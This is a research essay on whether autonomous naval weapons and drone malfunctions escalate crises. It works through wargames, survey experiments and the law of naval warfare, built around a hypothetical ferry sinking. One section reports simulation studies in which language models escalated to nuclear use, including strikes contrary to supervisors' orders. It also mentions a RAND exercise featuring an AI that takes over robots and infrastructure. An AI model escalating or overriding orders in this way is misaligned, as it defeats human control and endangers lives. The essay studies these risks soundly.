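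Crewed weapons have also been used after commanders ordered a halt. On 4 May 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered Germany's submarines to stop fighting. Three days later, *U-2336* sank two merchant ships off the coast of Scotland. Its captain said he had never received the order. The attack did not delay Germany's surrender, because Germany had already lost and the Allies did not need to wonder whether it was negotiating in good faith. A similar attack would matter far more during a truce between rivals that could both keep fighting, especially if one suspected the other of using the talks to gain time.

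A crew can also surface, hear the news on an ordinary radio and stop. An autonomous weapon stops only if it receives a message it can recognise and authenticate, or if it has a working timer. In the hypothetical incident, State A's officers had set a limit of 48 hours. If the timer works, it limits how long the danger lasts more reliably than any promise State A could make, although State B would have to trust State A that the timer exists.

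### How autonomous weapons might calm a crisis

Scharre identifies nine ways fully autonomous weapons could affect stability, five harmful and four helpful. One possible benefit is that political leaders would control their forces more tightly, because soldiers sometimes disobey orders. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane even though the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ordered his forces not to fire on such aircraft. A machine programmed with that order would presumably not have fired.

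President Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to attack if anyone shot down a U-2. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later recalled that when it happened, they decided it might have been an accident and held back. If they had programmed their first decision into a fleet of weapons, the attack would have gone ahead. People are poor at predicting what they will want in a situation they have never faced, and a weapon's instructions reflect only what its commanders wanted when they wrote them.

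Another argument is that autonomous weapons could make threats more believable. Horowitz imagined Kennedy's blockade of Cuba with unmanned ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade line. Soviet captains would have known that no American officer could decide at the last moment not to fire. But Kennedy could not have proved that the ships had those instructions without letting the Soviets read the code, and he would have made the same claim if he had been bluffing.

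Unpredictable weapons don't require such proof. If both sides fear what the weapons might do, they may keep their distance. This works only as long as people take the danger seriously, and Scharre thinks they will estimate it badly because they have so little experience with these weapons. In the hypothetical incident, fear of State A's drones kept forty tankers in port, but the ferry still sailed.

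Scharre thinks the effect of autonomous weapons on crisis stability depends mainly on whether they would do what people intended in real conditions. If they did, they would make crises more stable by giving leaders firmer control. But he expects unintended attacks to be a normal consequence of using them, so he concludes that their widespread use would probably make crises less stable.

### Accidents that did not lead to war

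Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that they knew of no accidental war, and that accidents had often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. Wars that begin because one side fears an imminent attack are also rare. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom they cite, found only three between 1816 and the 1990s: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack in 1967.

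Two incidents in 2022 fit that pattern. On 9 March, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, damaging property but killing nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. According to press reports, Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. It publicly protested and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not agree to.

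On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Early press reports, citing an American official, said the missile was Russian, which raised the possibility of an attack on a NATO member. Poland put some of its forces on higher alert. The next day, Polish and NATO leaders said that a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably gone astray and that they had no sign of a deliberate attack.

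In both cases, the evidence favoured an accident. Each involved a single missile, with few or no deaths and no second strike. India and Pakistan were in a fairly quiet period, so Pakistan had little reason to expect an attack. NATO had good reason to distrust Russia, but its members had tracking data that helped them work out where the missile had come from. State B, by contrast, would face seven hits and 300 deaths during a crisis, with the shipping lane still closed. The comparison is also limited because neither missile was an autonomous weapon.

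The longer record is also less reassuring than it seems. If thirty comparable accidents between hostile states had each carried a 10% risk of war, there would still be about a 4% chance that none would lead to war, so thirty accidents without a war would not rule out a risk slightly below 10%. War has sometimes been only narrowly avoided. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to crew members, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it.

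Whether an accident escalates depends on more than luck, because leaders can use it as an excuse for restraint. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet and Moscow blames the battery's targeting software. The United States can't check this, but it doesn't want to fight Russia, and the claim gives it a reason to propose inspections instead of air strikes. As Leys puts it, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." But he accepts that leaders might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility.

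Restraint is easier when the only loss is a machine. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but called it off less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. According to The Forge, the United States attacked Iranian radar and missile systems with cyber weapons instead. Players in wargames have also tended to retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft.

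But governments may take more risks if they have less to lose. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to go to war. Leys expects drone patrols over disputed territory to make crises "more likely but less dangerous". Whether that is an improvement depends on how often small clashes escalate. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, thinks this is hard to predict at sea, because a state that uses unmanned vessels to harass a rival may misjudge how the rival will respond.

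In 2018, a clash that began with the loss of a single drone escalated within hours. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, and Israel responded by striking air defences and other military sites near Damascus. According to The Forge, the exchange ended only after Russia intervened.

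The argument that losing a drone kills no one therefore covers only part of the danger, and it doesn't apply to State B. If State B's navy had sunk one of the stray drones, State A could have accepted the loss, but State B has lost 300 people, and their families will want to know how their government will respond.

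## What wargames and survey experiments show

No government is known to have faced an incident like the ferry sinking, so researchers ask officers and officials to respond to invented incidents. In a wargame, players take the roles of commanders or ministers and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. In a survey experiment, respondents read different versions of the same story, and researchers compare their answers.

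RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) drew on a wargame in which the players' forces included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve, although a rival in a real crisis might not notice the change. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games. It relied on one game, with no matching game using slower, crewed forces, so we can't tell how much of the escalation the autonomous systems caused.

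### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, compared responses to the loss of a drone with responses to the loss of a crewed plane. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which played American planners. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. The rest of the scenario was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on a plan.

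All three teams that lost a plane and its crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If three teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, random assignment would have given all three the crewed plane only 1 time in 35.

The players' discussions help explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone made jokes, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still worried about looking weak, and they proposed measures such as fighter escorts, a protest at the United Nations and a show of force. The teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked a single missile site, and another military hangars where few people were likely to die.

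Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference. In another of his games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, which fits Leys's expectation that drones would make crises more likely but less dangerous.

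Russia's behaviour in 2015 followed the same pattern. It publicly ignored Turkey's shootdown of a Russian drone that October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later.

These results are more relevant to State A losing a drone than to State B losing a ferry. The drone in the game was remotely piloted and harmed nobody, and the players treated its loss as a deliberate attack. If the findings apply to the ferry at all, they are discouraging, because all three teams wanted strikes after four deaths.

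### When the weapon itself misfires

A game from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, is much closer to the ferry incident. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes how 214 experts, in 48 teams, played senior American officials during a standoff near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were crowding an American aircraft carrier group. The Navy wanted to turn on a new AI system that could run all the group's defences, and the teams had to recommend rules for using it. The briefing gave the system's accuracy as 70–85% for some teams and 95–99% for others. The level of crew training it described also varied between teams.

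The president then turned the system on regardless of what the teams recommended, and a destroyer opened fire on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The organisers told every team that the system had not performed as intended. In some teams' scenario, China then condemned the attack but called for calm, while in others it was moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan.

China's posture affected what the teams did next. Neither the accuracy figure nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on their earlier recommendations, even though a system with 70% accuracy gets three threats in ten wrong. But with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the game could have detected only large effects. Researchers would probably notice if the share choosing some option rose from 30% to 70%, but they would usually miss a rise from 40% to 60%.

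After the misfire, 94% of the teams that had already made aggressive choices did so again, while 65% of the teams that had started out more cautiously made aggressive choices. These figures overstate how warlike the players were, because Lamparth and colleagues counted gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive actions.

Hoover has also run the game from the Chinese side. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing it in Washington in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot, and kept to that however bad the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway. This is one journalist's account of one session, but it suggests that people in a crisis may be less eager to hand control to machines than many alarming scenarios assume.

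In both versions, the players represent the country whose weapon misfired, so they know it was an accident. State B's leaders would not know that. The game's designers also scripted the victim's reaction. In the session Keating joined, they had American politicians call for payback and the US Navy begin joint patrols with Taiwan. Every team dealt with a machine's error and none with a sailor's, so the game cannot show whether it mattered that a machine made the error.

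### Blame and automated threats

A survey experiment could test that difference fairly cheaply by telling half the respondents that an officer had fired by mistake and the other half that software had. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh ran a similar experiment for *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015). His respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused the harm, but they also blamed its designers and programmers. If State B's public thinks the same way, State A's government will not escape blame by pointing to its software. However, Walsh did not test whether the victims of an attack would want to retaliate.

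People seem particularly uneasy about autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. That unease might make people angrier about a sinking by drones than about one by a crewed ship, but the survey did not ask about accidents, blame or retaliation. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were, if anything, more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as a strategic necessity.

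In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible. They gave British MPs and members of the public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

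This finding supports the idea behind Horowitz's automated blockade of Cuba, but it doesn't show how a state could prove that its threat is automated, because the scenario simply told respondents that it was. The machine in the experiment would also do exactly what its owner had announced. State A never threatened the ferry, so the finding provides little evidence of how State B would interpret the sinking.

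### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also run crisis games in which language models make the decisions. The best-known early study is by Rivera and colleagues (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design in detail. In each run, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues scored each action, from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback escalated the most.

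Those models are long out of date, but later ones have also made dangerous choices in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Models in that study launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisors' orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Keating reports that researchers at King's College London found in February 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were very likely to use tactical nuclear weapons in simulated wars.

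Small changes to the set-up can make a large difference to how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter reran the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate easily. They first lowered its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, and then, in a separate test, added a few dozen words to its instructions. The most effective addition was an instruction to think through ways of de-escalating before acting.

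| Set-up | Average escalation score | Score on the final day |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.37 | 11.1 |
| Lowest temperature | 3.33 | 6.7 |
| De-escalation instruction | 2.76 | 6.5 |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, but these were already rare in the original set-up, averaging 0.08 per country per run, or about six across eight countries and ten runs. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that avoided war by giving in to every demand would score very well.

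In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed rivals with a border dispute, and the models avoided war. Unlike the King's College study, this game set no goals for the players and let them describe their own moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from any disposition in the model, but they ran only a few games and do not know whether removing the goals or removing the menu mattered.

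Language models were also poor substitutes for human players, at least in 2024. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the Hoover game 80 times each. GPT-3.5, the oldest, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, but the more advanced GPT-4o matched them on only nine. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to their choices.

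We can learn little from these simulations about weapons that misfire, because the software in State A's drones classified boats and did not choose between sanctions and war. The simulations are more relevant to what happens the next morning if someone on State B's staff asks a language model how to respond. This is plausible, since Keating notes that the general commanding US forces in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT about command decisions. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that the wording of the request could affect how aggressive the advice is. State B's leaders could still reject the advice, unless they had come to trust the model too much.

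### The victim's decision

Each kind of study tests a different part of the argument about escalation:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can fast machines cause escalation that players did not intend? | RAND's wargame |
| Do people retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew? | Lin-Greenberg's games and survey |
| How does a country act after its own AI weapon misfires? | The Hoover games |
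| Does automation make a deliberate threat more believable? | Schwartz and Horowitz's survey |
| Might an AI adviser recommend escalation? | Language-model simulations |

None of them tests whether the victim of a malfunction would believe it was an accident and hold back, which is the decision State B faces. RAND's later Robot Insurgency exercise comes closer in that its players represent the side under attack. But the attacker in that exercise is an AI that has taken control of robots, drones, and water and power systems, not a rival government with a faulty weapon.

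Researchers could test this by adapting the Hoover game. Teams would play State B and receive the same report of the sinking, followed by an apology from State A. In half the games State A would blame its software, and in the other half a naval officer. If 60% of teams would strike back after an officer's error but only 40% after a software error, the researchers would need nearly 200 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about four times as many teams as played the Hoover game. At the same team size, it means almost 900 experts, who would still be responding to deaths they knew were fictional.

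## What the law of armed conflict covers and what it misses

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on ships that carry only civilian passengers, so the sinking of State B's ferry looks like a clear breach. State A's lawyers would reply that no armed conflict existed, that a malfunction is not an attack, and that nobody meant to hit a ferry. If they are right, a weapon can kill hundreds of people without anyone violating the law of armed conflict.

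### Does one mistaken strike start an armed conflict?

Most of the law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict exists. Article 2 of all four 1949 Geneva Conventions covers declared war and "any other armed conflict" between states but does not define "armed conflict". *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adopts a definition from a 1995 ruling by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which any resort to armed force between states is enough. The law applies even if the fighting is brief or a government denies that it is at war. The ICRC allows a few exceptions at sea, such as a scuffle when a coastguard boards another state's vessel over fishing rules.

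According to Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, hostilities by a highly autonomous craft would start an armed conflict even if its only opponent were another unmanned craft.

However, in a 2016 commentary, the ICRC also made an exception for situations that result from a mistake, or from individuals exceeding their authority, and that the state concerned does not endorse. State A would certainly disown the sinking. *International and Non-International Armed Conflicts*, a text on how this law applies to nuclear operations, rejects the exception. It argues that past wars may have begun by mistake, and that it is unclear whose endorsement would matter when a state's own armed forces have used force. It also argues that it is inconsistent to hold a state responsible for its forces' unauthorised acts while ignoring those acts when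 deciding whether a conflict exists.

The second objection seems the most serious, because the exception lets the state that made the mistake influence whether the law applies. But the exception may help keep a crisis small. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues...* (2026) explains that once an armed conflict exists, a navy may attack enemy warships without warning. If the sinking starts an armed conflict, the ferry's passengers gain legal protection too late to help them, and thousands of sailors on both sides become lawful targets. The separate rules on the use of force would still restrict what State B could do.

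Governments do not always treat an accidental strike as the start of an armed conflict. After India unintentionally launched a missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022, neither government appears to have claimed that one had begun. State A would have a weaker case than India for calling its strike an accident, because its officers had authorised lethal attacks, even though the drones hit the wrong target.

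Some scholars would narrow the law further. The University of Birmingham's *Confuse the law, protect the aggressor* argues that force by one side alone is not an armed conflict, because the drafters expressly included occupations that meet no resistance and would presumably have mentioned other one-sided uses of force if they had meant to cover them. On that view, no conflict exists until State B shoots back. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) make the more limited argument that killing another state's military personnel on a third state's territory does not automatically start a conflict with their state.

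*A Hypothetical About the Beginning of IAC* (Opinio Juris, 2020) describes a related dispute over which law governs the first shot of a conflict. Lawyers have traditionally held that the law of armed conflict does, while others say it applies only once fighting reaches some minimum intensity. The post argues instead that human rights law governs the first shot, because that shot starts the conflict, and that the law of armed conflict governs all later ones. Taken literally, this would put the first drone's hit on the ferry outside the law of armed conflict and the next six hits, less than a minute later, inside it.

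In practice, the gap is narrow. If State B fires back, the law covers everything that follows, including whatever the stray drones do next. Some duties also apply in peacetime. The ICRC notes that states must respect the Geneva Conventions "in all circumstances", and a state must review a new weapon's legality while developing it, often years before any war. The threshold matters most when a single accident kills people and both sides then hold their fire. That restraint is the best outcome for everyone else, but it leaves the victims' families to rely on the general rules of state responsibility.

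### Is a malfunction an attack?

Many rules on choosing targets apply only to an "attack". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The Protocol's rules on attacks apply to fighting at sea only when it may affect civilians on land, but Schmitt and Goddard note that lawyers widely accept equivalent customary rules for attacks on ships.

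Nathan Wood, a researcher on military ethics in Hamburg, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that a faulty drone does not perform an act of any kind. In his view, only people can attack in the legal sense. A drone merely "executes processes" for them, much as an artillery shell follows the path its crew gave it.

Wood nonetheless concludes that the law covers malfunctions, reasoning that whatever the drone does after launch is part of the attack that people began by launching it, so any breach must lie in their choices. On this view, State A could not claim that nobody had attacked the ferry, but State B would need evidence beyond the sinking itself to show what was wrong with the launch.

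Mines raised a similar problem when diplomats were negotiating the Protocol in the 1970s, because a mine may explode weeks after a crew lays it. One working group generally felt that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers somebody. By that test, State A's drones were attacking as soon as a ship they might mistake for a patrol boat came within reach.

The Protocol's definition of attack is fairly easy to apply when a malfunction kills people. It is harder to apply when a malfunction only closes a shipping lane, as with the forty tankers that stayed in port, because the drones did no violence to the ships and the crews were safe. The Protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, a broader category than attacks, but applying that duty to late cargo would be a stretch.

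### Honest mistakes and criminal ones

A commander who attacks the wrong target after careful checks has usually not broken the law of armed conflict. Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, under which courts judge people on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American military tribunal convicted him on other charges but acquitted him over the destruction in Norway because he could honestly have thought it necessary.

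Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, likewise warns against inferring from the damage that an attack was unlawful. A rocket attack that destroys civilian housing is not always indiscriminate, let alone a war crime.

Wood goes further and argues that the law can require an attacker to use a weapon known to make mistakes. He imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside, where up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone in the command centre. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood thinks the attacker must use the drone because it achieves the same result with fewer civilian deaths.

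One might object that the drone singles out the cleaner with the mop, while the bomb kills him only incidentally. Wood replies that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases, and that the cleaner is no better off being killed by the bomb. This reply is convincing for this example, where the errors are predictable and happen inside a lawful target. It helps State A less, because although State A's officers might have expected an occasional misidentified boat inside their box, the ferry was far outside it, in a lane that was not a military target.

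State B's lawyers would therefore concentrate on what State A did before anything went wrong. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Goddard stress that reviewers must assess the whole system in the surroundings where the navy plans to use it, since a good sensor and a good torpedo may work badly together. But a weapon can pass review because it would be lawful in empty ocean, and still be unlawful in a busy strait. States also conduct their own reviews and seldom publish them.

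The ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to each use of the weapon. Schmitt and Goddard give the example of an unmanned craft that cannot tell warships from civilian ships. It would be unlawful to send it into a port that both use or have it attack every ship in a shared lane. The same craft could lawfully attack an enemy convoy far out to sea, since merchant ships that sail under naval escort are also lawful targets. State A's drones were designed to tell ships apart and were assigned an area to stay in, so State B would have to show that State A's officers should have expected the drones to leave it.

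Commanders must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose the weapon that endangers civilians least without giving up military advantage, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. As one such precaution, Schmitt and Goddard suggest programming a craft not to fire when another ship is within its weapon's destructive radius.

The longer a weapon can attack without supervision, the less its owners can rely on what they knew at launch. A gunner can't recall a shell, but it usually lands within a minute or two, while the gunner's information is still current. State A's officers launched drones that could pick new targets for 48 hours, and left them free to do so if contact failed. The officers also couldn't easily claim that jamming was a surprise in a strait where both navies were preparing to fight.

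Proving a war crime is harder than proving a failure of precautions. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians, and its general rule requires intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower bar in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. It held that a wilful attack on civilians could include a reckless one, but not a merely negligent one. Applied to the ferry, and assuming that an armed conflict existed, the results might be:

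| State A's officers at launch | Breach of the law of armed conflict? | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to sink a ferry | Yes | Yes |
| Knew the drones often strayed into the lane, and did not care | Yes | Yes if recklessness is enough |
| Never tested the drones under jamming, though they could have | Probably | No |
| Tested thoroughly and met a fault that nobody could have foreseen | Probably not | No |

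### Harms that commanders need not weigh

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders do not have to weigh other kinds of harm under this rule, even if they foresee them.

The law's clearest omission is the lives of soldiers and sailors. Suppose a conflict had already begun and State A's commanders meant to sink one patrol boat as a warning, but a shared flaw made all thirty drones attack at once inside their box, sinking ten boats and killing 200 sailors. The sailors were lawful targets, so their deaths do not count towards proportionality, and unless a crew had clearly surrendered, State A has probably broken no rule on targeting. State B's government might be at least as angry as it was about the ferry. The law also omits friendly fire, since an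 allied airman is not "the adversary". A country's own military law usually deals with cases like the Patriot shootdowns.

Enemy forces are omitted deliberately, because armies could hardly fight under a rule that limited how many enemy soldiers they might kill. The omission of lost trade is consistent with the law's history. According to Just Security, the law has long allowed navies to wage economic warfare by searching and capturing merchant ships, seizing contraband and imposing blockades. If every delayed tanker counted, almost any battle near a shipping lane might be unlawful.

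But delays can also kill people. The ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) notes that war at sea profoundly affects civilians on land. The Global IHL Initiative's *Naval warfare* (2026), the outcome of consultations that Egypt, Indonesia and the ICRC chaired, warns that blockades and similar operations can cause hunger even in neutral countries. It asks navies to identify all reasonably foreseeable effects of their attacks on civilians, and to keep civilian navigation open as far as feasible. The document creates no new obligations, but some of what it describes is already law. For instance, a blockade is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. An accidental closure is not a blockade, so nobody makes that assessment beforehand.

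Another problem is that the proportionality test gives the least guidance for fleets whose weapons all share a flaw and so can fail together. Suppose State A's officers had estimated a 5% chance that a shared fault would send the drones into the lane, and a 20% chance that they would then sink a full ferry, killing 300 people. The chance of 300 deaths is 1%, and the average is three deaths. The Protocol refers to the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, but it does not explain whether the officers should count three deaths, 300 or, because the disaster is so unlikely, none. Three deaths might be acceptable to protect a naval base, but 300 almost certainly would not be.

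The proportionality test also leaves out the danger of a wider war. Civilians would die in such a war, but only after leaders on both sides had made further decisions, and lawyers do not normally count such remote deaths as incidental to the first attack. A naval officer deciding whether to launch may be thinking about a patrol boat worth a few million dollars, even though the launch could lead to a war between nuclear powers. The UN Charter's rules on the use of force are meant to address that danger, but they bind governments more than the officer choosing a drone's settings.

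### What the mine rules would require

The only treaty on naval mines is the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, usually called Hague VIII. Governments adopted it after Russia and Japan used contact mines so freely in their war of 1904–05 that the mines threatened commercial shipping. The treaty was a compromise, according to Chatham House, a London think tank, because emerging naval powers wanted to keep mines for blockades and for slowing down pursuers. It has only five substantive provisions.

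An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. An unanchored one must do so within an hour of its owner losing control of it. The side that lays mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and announce the danger area as soon as military needs allow. It may not mine an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial ships, and it must remove its mines when the war ends.

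Hague VIII applies more widely than its wording suggests. The text covers only automatic contact mines and torpedoes, and formally applies only if every state in the war has joined the convention. But Just Security reports that its provisions are generally considered customary law, which binds all states. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, add that its basic restrictions now apply to naval mines in general, including those that react to a ship's sound or magnetic field.

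The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of war at sea by lawyers and naval experts, covers some of the rest. It isn't binding, but navies often draw on it. It defines a mine partly by its purpose, which may be to sink ships or to deter them from entering an area. It requires states to record where they lay mines and to provide safe alternative routes for neutral ships. States must also give notice of the mines they lay, unless the mines can detonate only against military targets. Read strictly, this exception could not cover drones whose recognition software sometimes mistakes a ferry for a patrol boat, though a navy that trusted the software might think they qualified.

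According to Just Security's experts, a state may use mines to channel neutral ships but not to stop them from crossing an international strait. Iran might therefore have lawfully steered traffic away from the central lanes of the Strait of Hormuz if the remaining route had been safe and free. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* argues that Iran broke the rules by laying mines without tracking them, threatening ships instead of properly warning them, and leaving itself unable to make the mines harmless. It describes the breach as continuing for as long as the strait stays mined. Just Security has separately said that losing track of the mines is itself a breach of Hague VIII.

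Those conclusions depend on the disputed reports that Iran lost its mines. The claim of a continuing breach also calls for caution, because the duty to remove mines arises when active hostilities end, and the fighting has resumed. The duties to keep records and give notice apply during the fighting, so they provide a stronger basis for claiming a breach. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States had broken customary law by failing to give notice of mines in Nicaragua's harbours.

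If State A's drones had been mines, these rules would have applied, and following them would probably have saved the ferry. The drones would have had to become harmless within an hour of State A losing control, and the ferry did not sail into them until the second night. State A would also have had to warn mariners that thirty armed craft were missing. The warning would have embarrassed State A, but State B would have had far more reason to believe it than an explanation after the sinking.

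### Mine, torpedo or warship

No treaty says what an armed undersea drone is. It may travel like a submarine, wait like a mine, and then destroy itself like a torpedo. Nasu and Letts work through what each label would mean:

| Label | If the weapon fails | Rights at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | It must become harmless when control is lost, and its owner must give notice of the danger area | No right of passage |
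| Torpedo | It must sink or become harmless after missing its target | No right of passage |
| Warship | No rule requires it to become harmless | May pass through foreign waters and, in war, attack military targets |

The drone could plausibly be called a mine, because some existing naval mines already do some of what it does. The American Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, for example, travels to a chosen spot and waits for a particular kind of surface target. But Nasu and Letts doubt that the rules on mines clearly cover a vehicle that is itself the weapon.

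Whether a drone counts as a torpedo depends largely on whether the navy expects to recover and reuse it, because a torpedo is used only once. Even for a single-use drone, it is hard to know when the duty to become harmless begins. A torpedo has plainly missed once it passes its target and runs out of fuel, but a drone that has searched for a day without finding a patrol boat hasn't missed anything and can go on searching.

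A naval power would probably prefer to class its unmanned craft as warships, since that status brings the most rights and no duty to switch off. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard conclude that unmanned craft cannot meet this definition as it stands. Nasu and Letts are less sure, and expect the answer to depend on what states claim and what other states accept. The definition's wording goes back to a 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships, whose drafters had no reason to think about ships without crews.

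These arguments can lead to confrontations before any shooting starts. In December 2016, the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines, as an American survey ship was recovering it. The United States called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China returned it after five days. The glider was unarmed and collected data such as water temperature. Nasu and Letts's analysis suggests that if a similar craft carried a warhead, a coastal state might destroy it in its own waters and claim self-defence.

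The general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply however a drone is classified. Nasu and Letts argue that, except in self-defence, a drone without warship status can lawfully use force only if it comes from a warship that keeps sufficient control over it. State A's drones, out of contact and in the wrong lane, would have trouble meeting that condition. But none of these rules clearly requires an armed drone to shut down when its owner loses control of it. Schmitt and Goddard expect that the duties on mines and torpedoes will not be a serious obstacle for unmanned craft. They are probably right about the engineering, since a timer is cheap, but a navy may not want a shutdown rule that lets an hour's jamming disarm its fleet.

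### When nobody is to blame

Suppose a conflict did exist, and State A's officers had tested the drones thoroughly and chosen sensible limits, but a fault that nobody could have foreseen still killed the 300 passengers. In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that no one could be convicted of a war crime in such a case. Her example was an autonomous weapon that might sink a cruise ship without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed filling this accountability gap by making the state pay.

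Michael Schmitt had rejected a broader version of the argument a few years earlier, in a reply to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. He argued that people remain accountable even when nobody controls the particular attack, because they decide how to program the weapon and where to send it. Wood agrees, and attributes the failure to people choosing the wrong weapon for the task.

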